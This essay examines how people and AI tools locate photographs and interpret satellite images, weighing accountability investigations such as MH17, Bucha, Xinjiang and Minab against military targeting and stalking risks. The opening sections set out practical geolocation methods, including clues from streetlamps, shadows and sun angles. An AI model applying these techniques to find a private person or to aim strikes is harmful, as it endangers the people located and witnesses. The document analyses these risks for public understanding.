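# AI that locates photographs and reads satellite images: accountability, targeting and stalking

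## How photographs are located and satellite images are read

Geolocation means working out where an image was taken from what it shows, without GPS data attached to the file. It is a basic skill of open-source investigation (OSINT), which is research using publicly or commercially available material such as posted videos, maps and satellite images. Reporters use it to document war crimes, but armies and stalkers can use it too. Until recently it took training and patience, but general AI models can now often locate a single photograph, and specialised software finds aircraft, vehicles and damage in satellite images. How much these tools change depends on what people could already do by hand.

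### Locating a photograph

In a 2021 training exercise, Robin Taylor had to find the street shown in a photograph. The picture showed rows of small apartment buildings, black balconies and one white one, a parked white car, the house number 62 and an estate agent's sign beside a window. A reverse image search found nothing. The car's number plate had dark red lettering, which Taylor knew only from Belgium, though a Belgian car can easily be parked in France. The phone number on the sign belonged to an agency with a single office, in the Forest district of Brussels. Taylor mapped the agency's current listings and searched those neighbourhoods in Google Street View, but far too many streets looked like possible matches.

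Streetlamps helped more, because they vary a good deal across Brussels and the type in the photograph turned up mostly in the old, dense streets around Barrière de St Gilles. The lack of trees on the pavement ruled out the wider roads. The file was timestamped 09:15 on 18 April 2018, so Taylor could find the direction of the light using SunCalc, a website that plots the sun's position for any place and time. A triangle of shade on a roof then gave the direction of the street, if the roof ran parallel to it. Taylor searched a map for narrow streets with that bearing and within about five minutes found the door, the balconies and the number 62. The whole search took an hour and a half to two hours. Taylor was lucky to have the timestamp, since most social media platforms strip such data from uploads. Anyone can also alter it.

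The clues to a photograph's location depend on what it shows. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mostly from public material, keeps a catalogue of research tools. Its entry on the reference site GeoHints lists road lines, driving side, utility poles, post boxes, traffic lights and plants. The site covers some countries much better than others. In open country, investigators can use the skyline, the terrain and occasionally something more unusual. Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Access to information* mentions an image that investigators located by the condensation trails of aircraft overhead. In a video, the route can be the clue. *Building expertise through UGC verification* describes how one verifier sketched the streets that Libyan rebels walked in a video said to come from the town of Brega, then found the same pattern of roads in satellite imagery.

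Investigators who find a candidate location still have to confirm it, because many places look alike. PetaPixel's *A Russian Missile Crew Was Geolocated From Just This Photo* (2022) quotes Bellingcat's Aric Toler, who separates big-picture details, which an investigator can look for from above, from micro-details, which confirm the match. The photo was a 2013 group portrait that an anonymous sender said came from a Russian defence ministry building in Moscow. The brick pattern and a gutter drain were too small to look for in satellite images, but a three-sided flight of steps was big enough, and the team found a possible match. They confirmed it with a picture that a roofer had taken from the top of the building and posted on the Russian network VK. The number of stairs, the barred windows and the grey door all matched, eight years on. Street imagery can also confirm the location of more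 ordinary places. OSINT Curious' *Ten Minute Tip* (2020) compares a photo with Street View by its distant mountains, telegraph poles and road signs.

Shadows can also give the time. A shadow's direction shows the sun's compass bearing, and its length shows how high the sun was, because the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon equals the object's height divided by the shadow's length. Only the ratio matters, so an investigator can measure both on a screen without knowing the object's real height. In Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021), a researcher measured a guard at Jerusalem's Al Aqsa compound at 2.33 units and the guard's shadow at 3.53, which puts the sun about 33 degrees above the horizon. SunCalc gave a time of 09:37 for that angle, and the camera had recorded 09:43. The method needs a known place and date, level ground, a lens without much distortion,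 and a shadow that falls roughly at right angles to the line of sight. Each shadow length also occurs twice a day, so the investigator has to check the shadow's direction to tell morning from afternoon.

When the date is also unknown, a small error in measuring the sun's height can put the estimated date months off. In *Shadow analysis #2*, the Belgian laboratory Cylab tested the method on a photograph that its staff knew was taken on 18 March 2025. The lab estimated from the image that the sun was at 44.56 degrees, about seven degrees too high, and calculated that the sun stands that high at that spot only in July and August. The reverse calculation is less sensitive to error. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* takes a shadow with a known date and time and maps every place on Earth where it could have fallen, which makes it easy to rule out a suspected location.

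Locating an image can take anywhere from minutes to years. In a tutorial republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Youri van der Weide of Bellingcat describes taking five to ten minutes to locate an Instagram video filmed from an apartment window somewhere around Lisbon. The late-afternoon sun was over the sea to the right of the camera, so the camera faced south and the avenue below ran east to west. The far bank of the Tagus wasn't visible, so he searched west along the coast and found a matching palm-lined avenue in Oeiras. He ends by suggesting that readers think twice before posting the view from their own window. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* recounts how Bellingcat took 19 months to locate a Ukrainian military video of a Buk missile launcher. Many people, especially in the Russian media, had treated the video as strong evidence that Ukraine shot down Malaysia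 Airlines Flight 17, but it showed a camp south of Izyum, more than 150 km from the crash site.

### Reading a satellite image

On 11 October 2018, the day after Hurricane Michael came ashore, a satellite belonging to the American company Planet photographed the town of Mexico Beach, Florida. eoPortal's *Planet* prints the picture beside an earlier one, and the pair shows large areas of damage and inland flooding across the town. Most of the information comes from comparing the two. Each pixel from Planet's small satellites covers a square of ground 3 to 5 m wide, so a family house takes up only a handful of pixels, too few to inspect its roof.

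A satellite image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means more detail. A fighter aircraft 19 m long, about the size of an F-15, is 19 pixels long at a resolution of 1 m and about two pixels long at 10 m.

| Resolution | Length of the aircraft | What an analyst can make out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m (best commercial images) | about 63 pixels | Wings, tail and outline; enough to name a large fighter by type |
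| 3 m (Planet's daily images) | about 6 pixels | Hangars and aprons clearly; the aircraft at best as a speck |
| 10 m (free European images) | about 2 pixels | Runways and taxiways; no aircraft of this size |

The right-hand column is based on the grading system that US imagery analysts use, which the Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces. The scale uses ground-resolved distance, roughly the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate, which is usually two pixels or a little more. An image with 0.3 m pixels therefore resolves about 0.6 m or slightly more. That is easily sharp enough to identify an F-15 by type, which takes 1.2 to 2.5 m, but not quite sharp enough to pick out the fittings on a fighter's body, which takes 0.2 to 0.4 m. At 4.5 to 9 m, the scale's examples are large hangars and fixed radars. Above 9 m, an analyst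 can do little more at an airfield than tell the runways from the taxiways.

Buyers of satellite images care as much about revisit time as about detail. Revisit time is how long a satellite or fleet takes to photograph the same place again. A detailed image from last week is good enough for studying a runway or a fuel depot, but nearly useless for locating a jet that can leave in minutes. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, advertises up to 15 visits a day to one spot, with images reaching the ground as little as 15 minutes after the satellite takes them. Revisit time also limits how precisely investigators can date an event. If a building is intact in Monday's image and rubble in Tuesday's, they know it fell between the two, but if the images are five days apart, they can only place the collapse somewhere in those five days.

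Most high-resolution satellites cross every latitude at about 10:30 in the morning local time, according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), and a commander who knows that can keep trucks under cover until midday. Four of Vantor's six newest satellites fly tilted orbits and take pictures at varying times of day, but only between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south. That band includes Baghdad and Taipei but not Kyiv, so 15 visits a day is a best case.

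A customer can buy an existing image from an archive or order a new one, which is called tasking. For a tasking order, the operator points a satellite at the place on a coming pass. UP42's *Vantor*, a reseller's guide, lists both options, with a catalogue that goes back to 2001. Archived images show what a place looked like before a disaster or a strike, and they let an investigator check whether a building in a photograph existed at a given date. But older images can omit recent construction. Van der Weide warned that anyone who searched for the Lisbon apartment in Google's default satellite pictures might miss the newly built roundabout beside it.

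Everything so far concerns optical images, which are ordinary photographs and need daylight and a clear sky. Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same ground every five days, but according to eoPortal, that schedule aims to provide only one cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes, using centimetre-long waves that pass through cloud. With an ordinary radar, fine detail would require an impractically long antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that a satellite using 5 cm waves would need one about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. SAR simulates a long antenna by combining many echoes that a short one collects as it flies along. Ager's *An Overview of SAR Imaging* explains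 that operators can electronically choose between fine detail over a small area and coarse detail over a wide one. Unlike photographs, SAR images have no natural colour and are covered in grainy speckle, and buildings look bright where the pulse has bounced twice. An untrained person who can partly interpret an optical image of an airfield may be unable to interpret a radar image of it. Capella Space sells radar images at 25 and 50 cm resolution, and software that classifies the aircraft in them as fighters, bombers or transports.

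Vantor, which traded as DigitalGlobe until 2017 and as Maxar Technologies until 2025, has the longest history in high-resolution imagery. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists ten satellites in the company's fleet, the sharpest at 31 cm. Vantor also resells radar images from Umbra. Planet built its business on frequent imaging. Its small Dove satellites photograph nearly the whole Earth every day at 3 to 5 m, and its larger SkySats reach 50 cm. Each company is now expanding into the other's specialty. Planet (2026) has opened a Berlin factory that can scale to 60 satellites of the 30 cm class a year, while Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets* reports that Vantor wants a 40 cm fleet for frequent monitoring and a sharper one at 20 cm.

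Customers who cannot or will not buy from American companies can go to Airbus, whose Pléiades Neo satellites also offer 30 cm resolution, or to Chinese firms such as Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which runs the large Jilin-1 fleet and sells images with pixels well under a metre. The European Union's Sentinel satellites provide free images. *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025) lists a resolution of 10 m and free, open data for Sentinel-2. Sentinel-1, which uses radar, has produced images since 2014, and Piksel's *Radar Backscatter Satellite Data* offers them at 20 m with 6 to 12 days between passes. Sentinel images are detailed enough to map floods and forests but far too coarse to identify a fighter jet.

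### Dual use, uplift and the dispute over limits

A technology is dual-use when the same product serves both peaceful or protective purposes and harmful ones. Geolocation is dual-use even without AI. On 7 April 2022 the Ukrainian channel 1+1 broadcast a report from a Kyiv factory that was refitting captured Russian equipment. *Killer Coordinates*, by Dorjbayar, Mehta and colleagues, shows that Rybar, a group that supports the invasion, worked out the factory's location and published the coordinates. Rybar used the same skill that Taylor used in Brussels. On 16 April Russian missiles hit the plant and killed at least three civilians. The published coordinates may have helped the Russian military target the plant, though it could have found a large factory in Kyiv by other means.

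The doubt about what Rybar's post added is a doubt about uplift, meaning what a tool lets people do beyond what they could already do. Uplift depends on how skilled the user already is. Van der Weide, who can find an apartment in ten minutes, gains little from a model that finds it in ten seconds, while somebody with a grudge and no training gains the entire ability. On a picture like the Buk video, which experts could not locate for 19 months, a model that worked would help everyone.

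People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Many investigators want images on sale and models unrestricted, because governments and armies rarely volunteer evidence against themselves. Security officials want the power to delay or block images of a war zone, because a picture that documents one strike can help an attacker aim another. Privacy advocates worry more about the models. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that AI can turn an ordinary holiday photograph into sensitive personal information, and calls for governance that addresses this risk. Others think limits on the resolution a company may sell or on what a model will answer mostly fail, because somebody else sells the same thing.

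The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts that people can check. These include how much a model adds to what a patient person with a map can do, and whether reporters, armies or stalkers have gained the most so far. The disagreement also depends heavily on whether a customer turned away by a company in Colorado can get an equivalent image elsewhere before the aircraft they want to see has moved.

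## Investigators who want imagery and models kept open

In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the open-source investigator Benjamin Strick says the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, while people still dispute what happened. If no images come out in that window, he argues, the public has to trust states' claims just when someone should be testing them. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, describes a milder effect in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). He says Bellingcat can still work with older images but has to qualify its findings more heavily until new ones arrive.

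After a strike or a massacre, the suspects often know the most about what happened and may control the site, but a satellite operator can photograph it without their permission. Emily Tripp, director of Airwars, a London organisation that monitors harm in conflicts, told CJR that Planet's images had helped Airwars document harm from American actions in Yemen in 2025. She said the images had also helped it identify the Israeli vehicles that probably carried out the 2023 attack on the Lebanese border that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah.

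These investigators want satellite images sold quickly and to anyone, and many also want general AI models to be allowed to locate photographs. The evidence for the first demand is much stronger, because they did most of their best-known work without AI.

### Cases built by hand

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. That day and the next, people posted pictures of a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft launcher, moving through towns that Russian-backed separatists held. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists’ Buk* (2014) traces the launcher from Donetsk to Snizhne, where it came off its trailer about three hours before the crash. A later video from Luhansk shows it with one missile missing. Bellingcat's *Is this the Launch Site of the Missile* (2015) names Zuhres and Torez as the stops between Donetsk and Snizhne.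 The team found these stops much as Taylor found the street in Brussels, by matching each picture to a place.

According to The Moscow Times' *The Devil in the Details*, the number on the launcher's side had a 3 and a 2 with an unreadable digit between them. To identify the launcher, the team searched Russian social media for older photos of launchers 312, 322 and 332, compared the dents in the skirt along the chassis, and concluded that it was 332. Kyiv Post reports that the team also found 15 social media videos of a convoy that had taken the launcher from a brigade in Kursk towards the Ukrainian border that summer.

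In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men in their absence to life imprisonment for the downing of flight MH17. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) shows that the judges relied on much more than pictures of the missile launcher. They started with photographs of the missile's smoke trail. A witness had taken some of them from a balcony in Torez, and forensic examiners checked the camera and memory card while the Dutch weather service checked the time. Other photographs came from a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set gives only a direction, but the two directions cross just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a farm field there show that a dark patch appeared between 16 and 20 July 2014, with tracks over three metres wide running into it. An eyewitness, intercepted calls, phone-mast records and missile fragments from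 the wreckage and a crew member's body also supported the conclusion that a missile fired from this field hit the plane. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace.

The open-source work held up, but it was only one of several kinds of evidence. Pictures of a launcher also do little to show who is responsible for it. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) records that the judges acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, who had seen the launcher that day but had no proven part in using it.

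BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) describes how reporters used censored map tiles to look for camps in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state was detaining Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. The team, which began work in the summer of 2018, noticed that the Chinese service Baidu Maps showed grey tiles over a known camp at one zoom level. They checked six known camps and found grey tiles over five; a visitor had reported that the sixth was closed. Across the region they counted 5 million masked tiles, which covered mines, power plants and army bases as well as camps. Camps need building materials, staff, electricity and roads, so the team kept only the tiles near towns and major routes, which left about 50,000 places.

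They began comparing these one by one with recent satellite images in a web tool they had built. After 10,000, they had learned what the new compounds looked like and where they tended to be, often on an industrial estate at the edge of a town. They then searched county by county. They found 428 sites with the hallmarks of prisons or detention centres. They judged that 315 were in use for the internment programme, 50 were closed or probably closed, and 63 were older prisons. They left out another 14 that other researchers had listed, because the satellite evidence was weak.

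People made the judgements here, and the software only helped them keep track. At a minute each, 50,000 places would take one person more than 800 hours, so a trained model might have saved a lot of time. Relying on Baidu's masking also left a gap, since the team later found that Baidu did not mask city centres. The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021. China's state press attacked it, and Global Times' *Netizens, local residents disprove satellite imagery-based accusations on Xinjiang* disputes a site in Shule county and dismisses the whole list as guesswork from satellite images alone. The list of 428 places may well contain mistakes, since reporters could rarely visit them, but the team also had testimony that the state often held people in the older detention centres before moving them to camps.

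In Bucha, outside Kyiv, investigators needed only to establish when the bodies had appeared. After pictures of dead civilians on Yablonska Street emerged at the start of April 2022, Russia's defence ministry suggested that somebody had put the bodies there after its troops left around 30 March. The New York Times' *Satellite images show bodies lay in Bucha for weeks despite Russian claims* (2022) compares images from Maxar (now Vantor) taken on different days. Dark objects about the size of a body appear on the street between 9 and 11 March. At least 11 of them are in the same positions as corpses that a local council member filmed on 2 April.

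Even at a resolution of 0.3 m, a body is about six pixels long and two wide, so nobody could recognise a person from it. But 11 dark shapes stayed in place for three weeks exactly where a camera on the ground then found 11 bodies, and that match is hard to put down to chance. Others checked the result independently. AFP's *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim* matches a satellite image from 19 March with photographs that its own team took two weeks later. DW's *Fact check* examines a video in which a corpse seemed to move in a car's side mirror, but the surroundings in the mirror shifted with it. The Kremlin went on calling the images fake. The New York Times said that the causes of death were unclear. The images show that the bodies were there while Russian troops held the town, but they can't show who fired.

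Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab makes the same kind of comparison across whole cities. On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, took El Fasher in Darfur after a siege of about 18 months. Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) describes the lab's first report after the city fell, published on 27 October. Images from that day showed reddish ground and objects consistent with bodies, neither of which appeared in earlier images.

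Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* reports that the Yale lab identified 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in images from 26 October to 1 November, and followed them until 28 November. By then 108 had changed in size, including 57 that had disappeared, which suggested that somebody was removing the bodies. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) says the lab assessed the objects by their size, when they appeared, and whether they lay near reddish stains that later turned brown, as blood does. The area is about 700 square kilometres, or nearly 8 billion pixels at 0.3 m, and analysts appear to have found the clusters by comparing images from different dates, without a model. The lab said it could not determine with high confidence that all the disturbed earth it found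 was mass graves.

Two UN bodies have since reached similar conclusions by other means. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and verified 25 videos. It cites the Yale lab on the 31 km of earth walls that the RSF built around the city and on the burning of corpses at the Saudi Hospital, where attackers killed an estimated 460 or more people. OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports the UN Human Rights Office's minimum count, which draws on interviews with 140 victims and witnesses. The office found this count consistent with satellite analysis. Middle East Eye describes the Yale findings as pointing to tens of thousands of bodies, but counting the dead in a cluster a few pixels across is largely guesswork.

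El Fasher is also the hardest case for those who hope openness prevents atrocities. The Yale lab published its finding about the walls on 28 August 2025, two months before the city fell. The UN mission concluded that no party took effective measures to protect the people inside, despite repeated warnings.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Iran was blocking most Western media, so the first independent evidence came from satellite images. *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Planet's images, examined by the American broadcaster NPR, showed what looked like precision hits on seven buildings in one compound. The compound had at one point been a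 naval base of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard, and older images show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. A clinic on the site got its own wall in 2023 or 2024. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security at Middlebury College, told NPR that the planners might have used outdated information.

On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had done it, with its own inaccurate weapons. The next day Mehr, an Iranian news agency, posted a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Bellingcat was the first to work out where the video was filmed. NPR confirmed the location, a housing development under construction across the street, partly from the sign at the clinic's entrance. Frankel, reporting for the Associated Press, describes a separate check that matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles to satellite images.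 Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was using in this war. Lewis added that it did not look like any known Iranian cruise missile.

The video came from one side in the war, and it doesn't show the school being hit. It shows a missile striking what is probably the clinic, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. Browne and Ismay (2026), who investigated the strike for the New York Times, therefore wrote that an American missile had "likely" hit the school. They inferred this from the precision of the damage and from its timing, which coincided with the attack on the base. Bellingcat later used longer footage to strengthen the evidence for the sequence of strikes. Its *Two Waves of Bombing* describes how researchers stitched the frames of one video into a panorama, matched the buildings on the skyline,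 and drew sightlines to work out which parts of the compound three missiles had struck. Investigators did all of this by eye and with maps. Whether software helped the American military choose the target is a separate dispute.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the work, saying that "open source is not the place" to settle what had happened. GIJN notes that by early April many news organisations were reporting that the military's own investigation had found the United States responsible. According to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), the administration had still not said so publicly in July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were then demanding the findings.

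This case gives the strongest support to Strick's argument about the first days. On 11 March Planet extended a hold on its images of the region to 14 days. If that rule had applied from the start of the war, no picture of the damaged compound could have come out before 14 March, a week after Trump blamed Iran. The other cases support a narrower claim. A delay would have hindered those investigations very little, because the decisive images of Bucha were more than three weeks old when reporters used them, and the MH17 judges worked years after the crash. Permanently withholding the images would have removed the best evidence of timing at Bucha and one of several supports for the MH17 verdict.

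### Searches that software does

AI has helped investigators most when they know what they are looking for but have too much ground to search. In December 2023 the New York Times published a search for large bomb craters in southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Its reporters programmed an AI tool to find craters in satellite images, and it flagged more than 1,600 candidates. The reporters reviewed these by hand and discarded shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They then measured the rest, because experts had told them that a crater about 40 feet (12 m) across usually means a 2,000-pound bomb. They found 208 craters of that size, some with the help of drone footage.

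Only about one in eight of the software's candidates were counted, although some of the others were real craters that were too small. A reporter checking the candidates can delete a water tower that the software mistook for a crater, but won't see a crater that the software missed. The count of 208 is therefore a minimum, and the Times said it had probably missed many.

Illegal gold mines are easier to find with this kind of search because they leave large bare scars in green forest that show up even in free 10 m images. In 2022 the Venezuelan news site Armando.info and the Spanish newspaper El País, working with the technical group Earthrise Media, used a trained model to search southern Venezuela and reported more than 3,700 mining sites. Airstrips are harder to find because a dirt runway in the Amazon may be only a pixel or two wide at that resolution and look much like a short stretch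 of road, so somebody has to check each candidate in a sharper image. The New York Times counted 1,269 unregistered airstrips in the Brazilian Amazon the same year, after reporters went through thousands of satellite images.

During the 2026 war, Bellingcat also mapped damage across Iran and the Gulf with a tool that uses Sentinel-1's free radar data, according to CJR. An intact building sends back a strong echo, which changes if the building collapses. Software can compare the echoes from before and after a date and mark the places where the change is larger than usual. This needs only ordinary statistics, so it hardly counts as AI. No American company can cut off the images. But Sentinel-1's usual product blurs together objects less than about 20 m apart, and days pass between its images, so a map like this can miss a single damaged house and will often arrive after Strick's 72 hours. New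 construction can also change an echo. Reporters can best use the map to decide where a sharper image would be worth buying.

Investigators are warier of chatbots that name a place from a photograph. In 2025 Bellingcat compared 24 AI tools on its own holiday pictures. Its *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* warns readers not to rely on the answers alone, because most of the models invented something at some point and even the best could be confidently wrong. Models have changed a lot since then, but investigators still have to confirm any location a model suggests. The same article reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew the older model that had done best in Bellingcat's earlier trial. That withdrawal is a better argument for openness than any test score, because it shows that investigators who rely on one company's model can suddenly lose access to it, as they can with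 one company's images.

### Where the case is weaker

Investigators and police both make mistakes. In October 2017 the international team investigating MH17 published a new photograph of the Buk missile launcher and said it was probably taken in the town of Makeevka. Bellingcat's *New MH17 Photograph Geolocated to Donetsk* (2017) places it instead at 78 Prospekt Ilycha in Donetsk, and the Dutch judges later put the launcher on the same avenue. Outsiders could correct the error in a day because the team had published the picture.

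A worse mistake followed the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023. Israeli and American officials, and several news organisations, interpreted a clip from Al Jazeera's live broadcast as showing a Palestinian rocket failing in flight just before the blast. The New York Times then traced the object through other videos and concluded that it had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital, which left the cause of the blast unsettled. Several teams of professionals had misread the same few seconds of video, at the time when Strick says independent checking matters most. Working quickly makes such errors more likely, and people can go on believing a trusted newsroom's mistake after it is corrected.

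Fabricated images are an old problem that is growing. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, mentions misdated and heavily edited satellite images in the MH17 dispute, and the Dutch judges found that evidence from the Russian authorities was repeatedly forged or showed clear signs of tampering. Generative AI makes such images easier to make. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* describes an aerial picture of a ruined American base that spread on social media in April 2026. The British fact-checkers compared it with genuine satellite images of several US bases in Kuwait and found no match for its layout. They also found an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images.

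Old images were enough to expose that picture because its maker had invented the whole base. A forger who added craters to a real image would pass the layout test, and only a recent genuine image could show whether the craters were real. This supports the investigators' demand for fresh imagery from several suppliers. In the 2026 war, Washington Post reporters had to check images released by Iran against older Planet images and low-resolution European ones.

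The argument for openness is weaker for the people whom investigators expose. When Bellingcat identified Russian soldiers who had driven in the Buk convoy, it gave their names to official investigators and kept them out of its public report, according to The Moscow Times (2017). BuzzFeed News withheld the names of its interpreters. The Dutch court criticised prosecutors for showing the MH17 suspects' names and photographs at press conferences, calling this a potential, though limited, infringement of their privacy.

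Witnesses who film are harder to protect, because locating a picture also locates the person who took it. The smoke-trail photographs from Snizhne led the court to a block of flats in a separatist-held town. CJR reports that authorities in the Gulf states detained dozens of people during the 2026 war while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Police can use a published geolocation of such a video to find the balcony where it was filmed. An investigator can publish the site of the explosion and leave out the camera's position, but anyone with the original video and a capable model can work out that position.

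Tripp worries instead about harm that nobody photographs. She told CJR that investigators increasingly needed access to expensive satellite imagery to tell a story of harm and have powerful people believe it. Many of the investigations above depended on a company's goodwill. Maxar supplied the Bucha images, and Planet gave BuzzFeed News access to its high-resolution pictures and pointed a satellite at places nobody had photographed sharply since 2006. A single high-resolution image from Airbus costs a few hundred dollars, a minor expense for a large newspaper but a significant one for a small group following hundreds of strikes. Satellite images also can't show killings indoors. Much of the worst violence in El Fasher took place inside the university and the hospital, and the UN mission knows about it mainly because survivors described it.

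## Security officials who want imagery limited because it guides attacks

On 2 March 2026, two days into the war with Iran, CNN published satellite images of a smoking American operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Iranian drone had just killed six American service members there, and the Pentagon had not yet given the details. CJR cites the report as an example of how much reporters relied on commercial images. But Iranian officers could see from the same pictures that the drone had hit the right building, and how much of it still stood. Armies call this battle damage assessment and use it to decide whether to fire again.

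Some people who want limits agree with reporters that satellite images sometimes serve the public interest. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, grants this in the committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026), but he objects to near-real-time publication of precise, labelled images that show anyone the type, number and location of American equipment.

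### Spying without a spy agency

The KH-9, an American spy satellite of the Cold War, took pictures for days or weeks and then ejected the film in capsules. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power, explains in the aviation magazine FlightGlobal that an aircraft caught the capsules in midair as they parachuted down near Hawaii. Trained analysts then had to find and identify what the pictures showed. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026) quotes Dahm as saying that anyone with a laptop and a credit card can now order a picture of virtually any place on Earth.

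Iran's Revolutionary Guard had more to gain from published satellite images than most armies. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times investigation, reports that the best satellite the Guard had launched itself took images at about 5 m, too coarse to identify aircraft. Attacks in 2025 and 2026 also hit the ground stations through which Iran controls its satellites. Bombing ground stations achieves much less if a company then posts sharper images on social media with the aircraft already identified.

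Labels could also help an attacker choose what to hit. The trade publication Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) argues that Iran has few missiles to spare and can waste fewer if it knows where the radars, fuel and parked aircraft are. It describes what Iran could do and gives no evidence from a particular strike, but the argument makes military sense. American officials can also draw on their own experience. Dahm told Zwartz and Calderwood that the United States had sent Ukraine a lot of commercial imagery in real time, and that this hurt Russian forces on the battlefield.

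### What MizarVision posted

MizarVision, the company that alarmed Washington, is a Chinese firm that analyses satellite images with AI. The US government lists it as Meentropy Technology (Hangzhou), although FlightGlobal puts its headquarters in Shanghai. It began in 2021 and has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. The Chinese state owns 5.5 per cent of it. Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Zwartz and Calderwood that this is a small stake by Chinese standards. MizarVision is not part of the Chinese military but holds the certificate needed to supply it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*.

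MizarVision, which owns no satellites, combines other companies' satellite images with the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. Its software marks aircraft types, air-defence batteries and ships. The company says it aims to democratise geospatial intelligence, and many open-source investigators would describe their own work in similar terms.

*Find the F-22*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet before the war, lists what was already public. MizarVision had counted 16 tanker aircraft and six E-3s at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The E-3 is a large radar plane that directs other aircraft, and the United States has few of them. Other posts showed dozens of aircraft and a Patriot air-defence battery at Al Udeid in Qatar, and a battery of THAAD, a longer-range missile-defence system, at Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan.

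The posts became more frequent in the last week of February. MizarVision had joined X in January and posted there for the first time on 24 February. That day it also published the positions of Patriot launchers at Prince Sultan. On 26 February it showed the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, with planes on its deck, after the ship left Crete, and a second carrier, the Abraham Lincoln, meeting a supply ship off Oman. On 27 February it counted seven F-22 stealth fighters on the tarmac at Ovda in southern Israel and four on the runway, and published another image of Prince Sultan with dozens of aircraft. The war began the next day. Less than 48 hours after the 27 February image of Prince Sultan was posted, an Iranian strike on the base fatally wounded an American service member.

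In a post of 28 February, MizarVision followed the broadcast signal of a P-8A patrol aircraft from Bahrain to a patch of the Arabian Sea, and suggested that the aircraft was guarding the carrier Lincoln. FlightGlobal describes the carrier as operating in that area. An analyst could make this inference from flight data without a picture of the ship.

MizarVision did not treat every country alike. On 2 February it posted a picture of an Iranian drone carrier without giving the ship's location. Dahm also found it odd that a business would give such work away for so long, and suspected that somebody else was paying for it, though this is unconfirmed. MizarVision did not respond to the ABC or the Inquirer.

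### The intelligence assessment and the sanctions

Zwartz and Calderwood of the Australian broadcaster ABC published their report on 5 April. Their main source worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the intelligence branch of the American military, and a US government source in Australia separately confirmed the classified assessment. The DIA source said it was known that people in the Revolutionary Guard were monitoring MizarVision's material, and that this "would have aided" them in ranking targets. The source added that Iran had then hit the specific equipment identified in the posts, as well as the bases.

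The two sources make it very likely that the assessment exists, but they can't show that it is right, and nobody has published the evidence behind it. The claim that the Guard read the posts is plausible, since the posts were public and concerned forces that were about to attack Iran. The agency inferred how much the posts helped. In the first days of the war, FlightGlobal reported that it was unclear whether Iran had used the images at all, and the Inquirer found American officials and intelligence experts divided over whether such firms posed a real threat. Dennis Wilder, formerly of the CIA, suggested to the Inquirer that the posts might partly be advertising for Chinese intelligence, which had failed to foresee the American capture of Venezuela's president. MizarVision claims on its website that it tracked the build-up to that capture months in advance.

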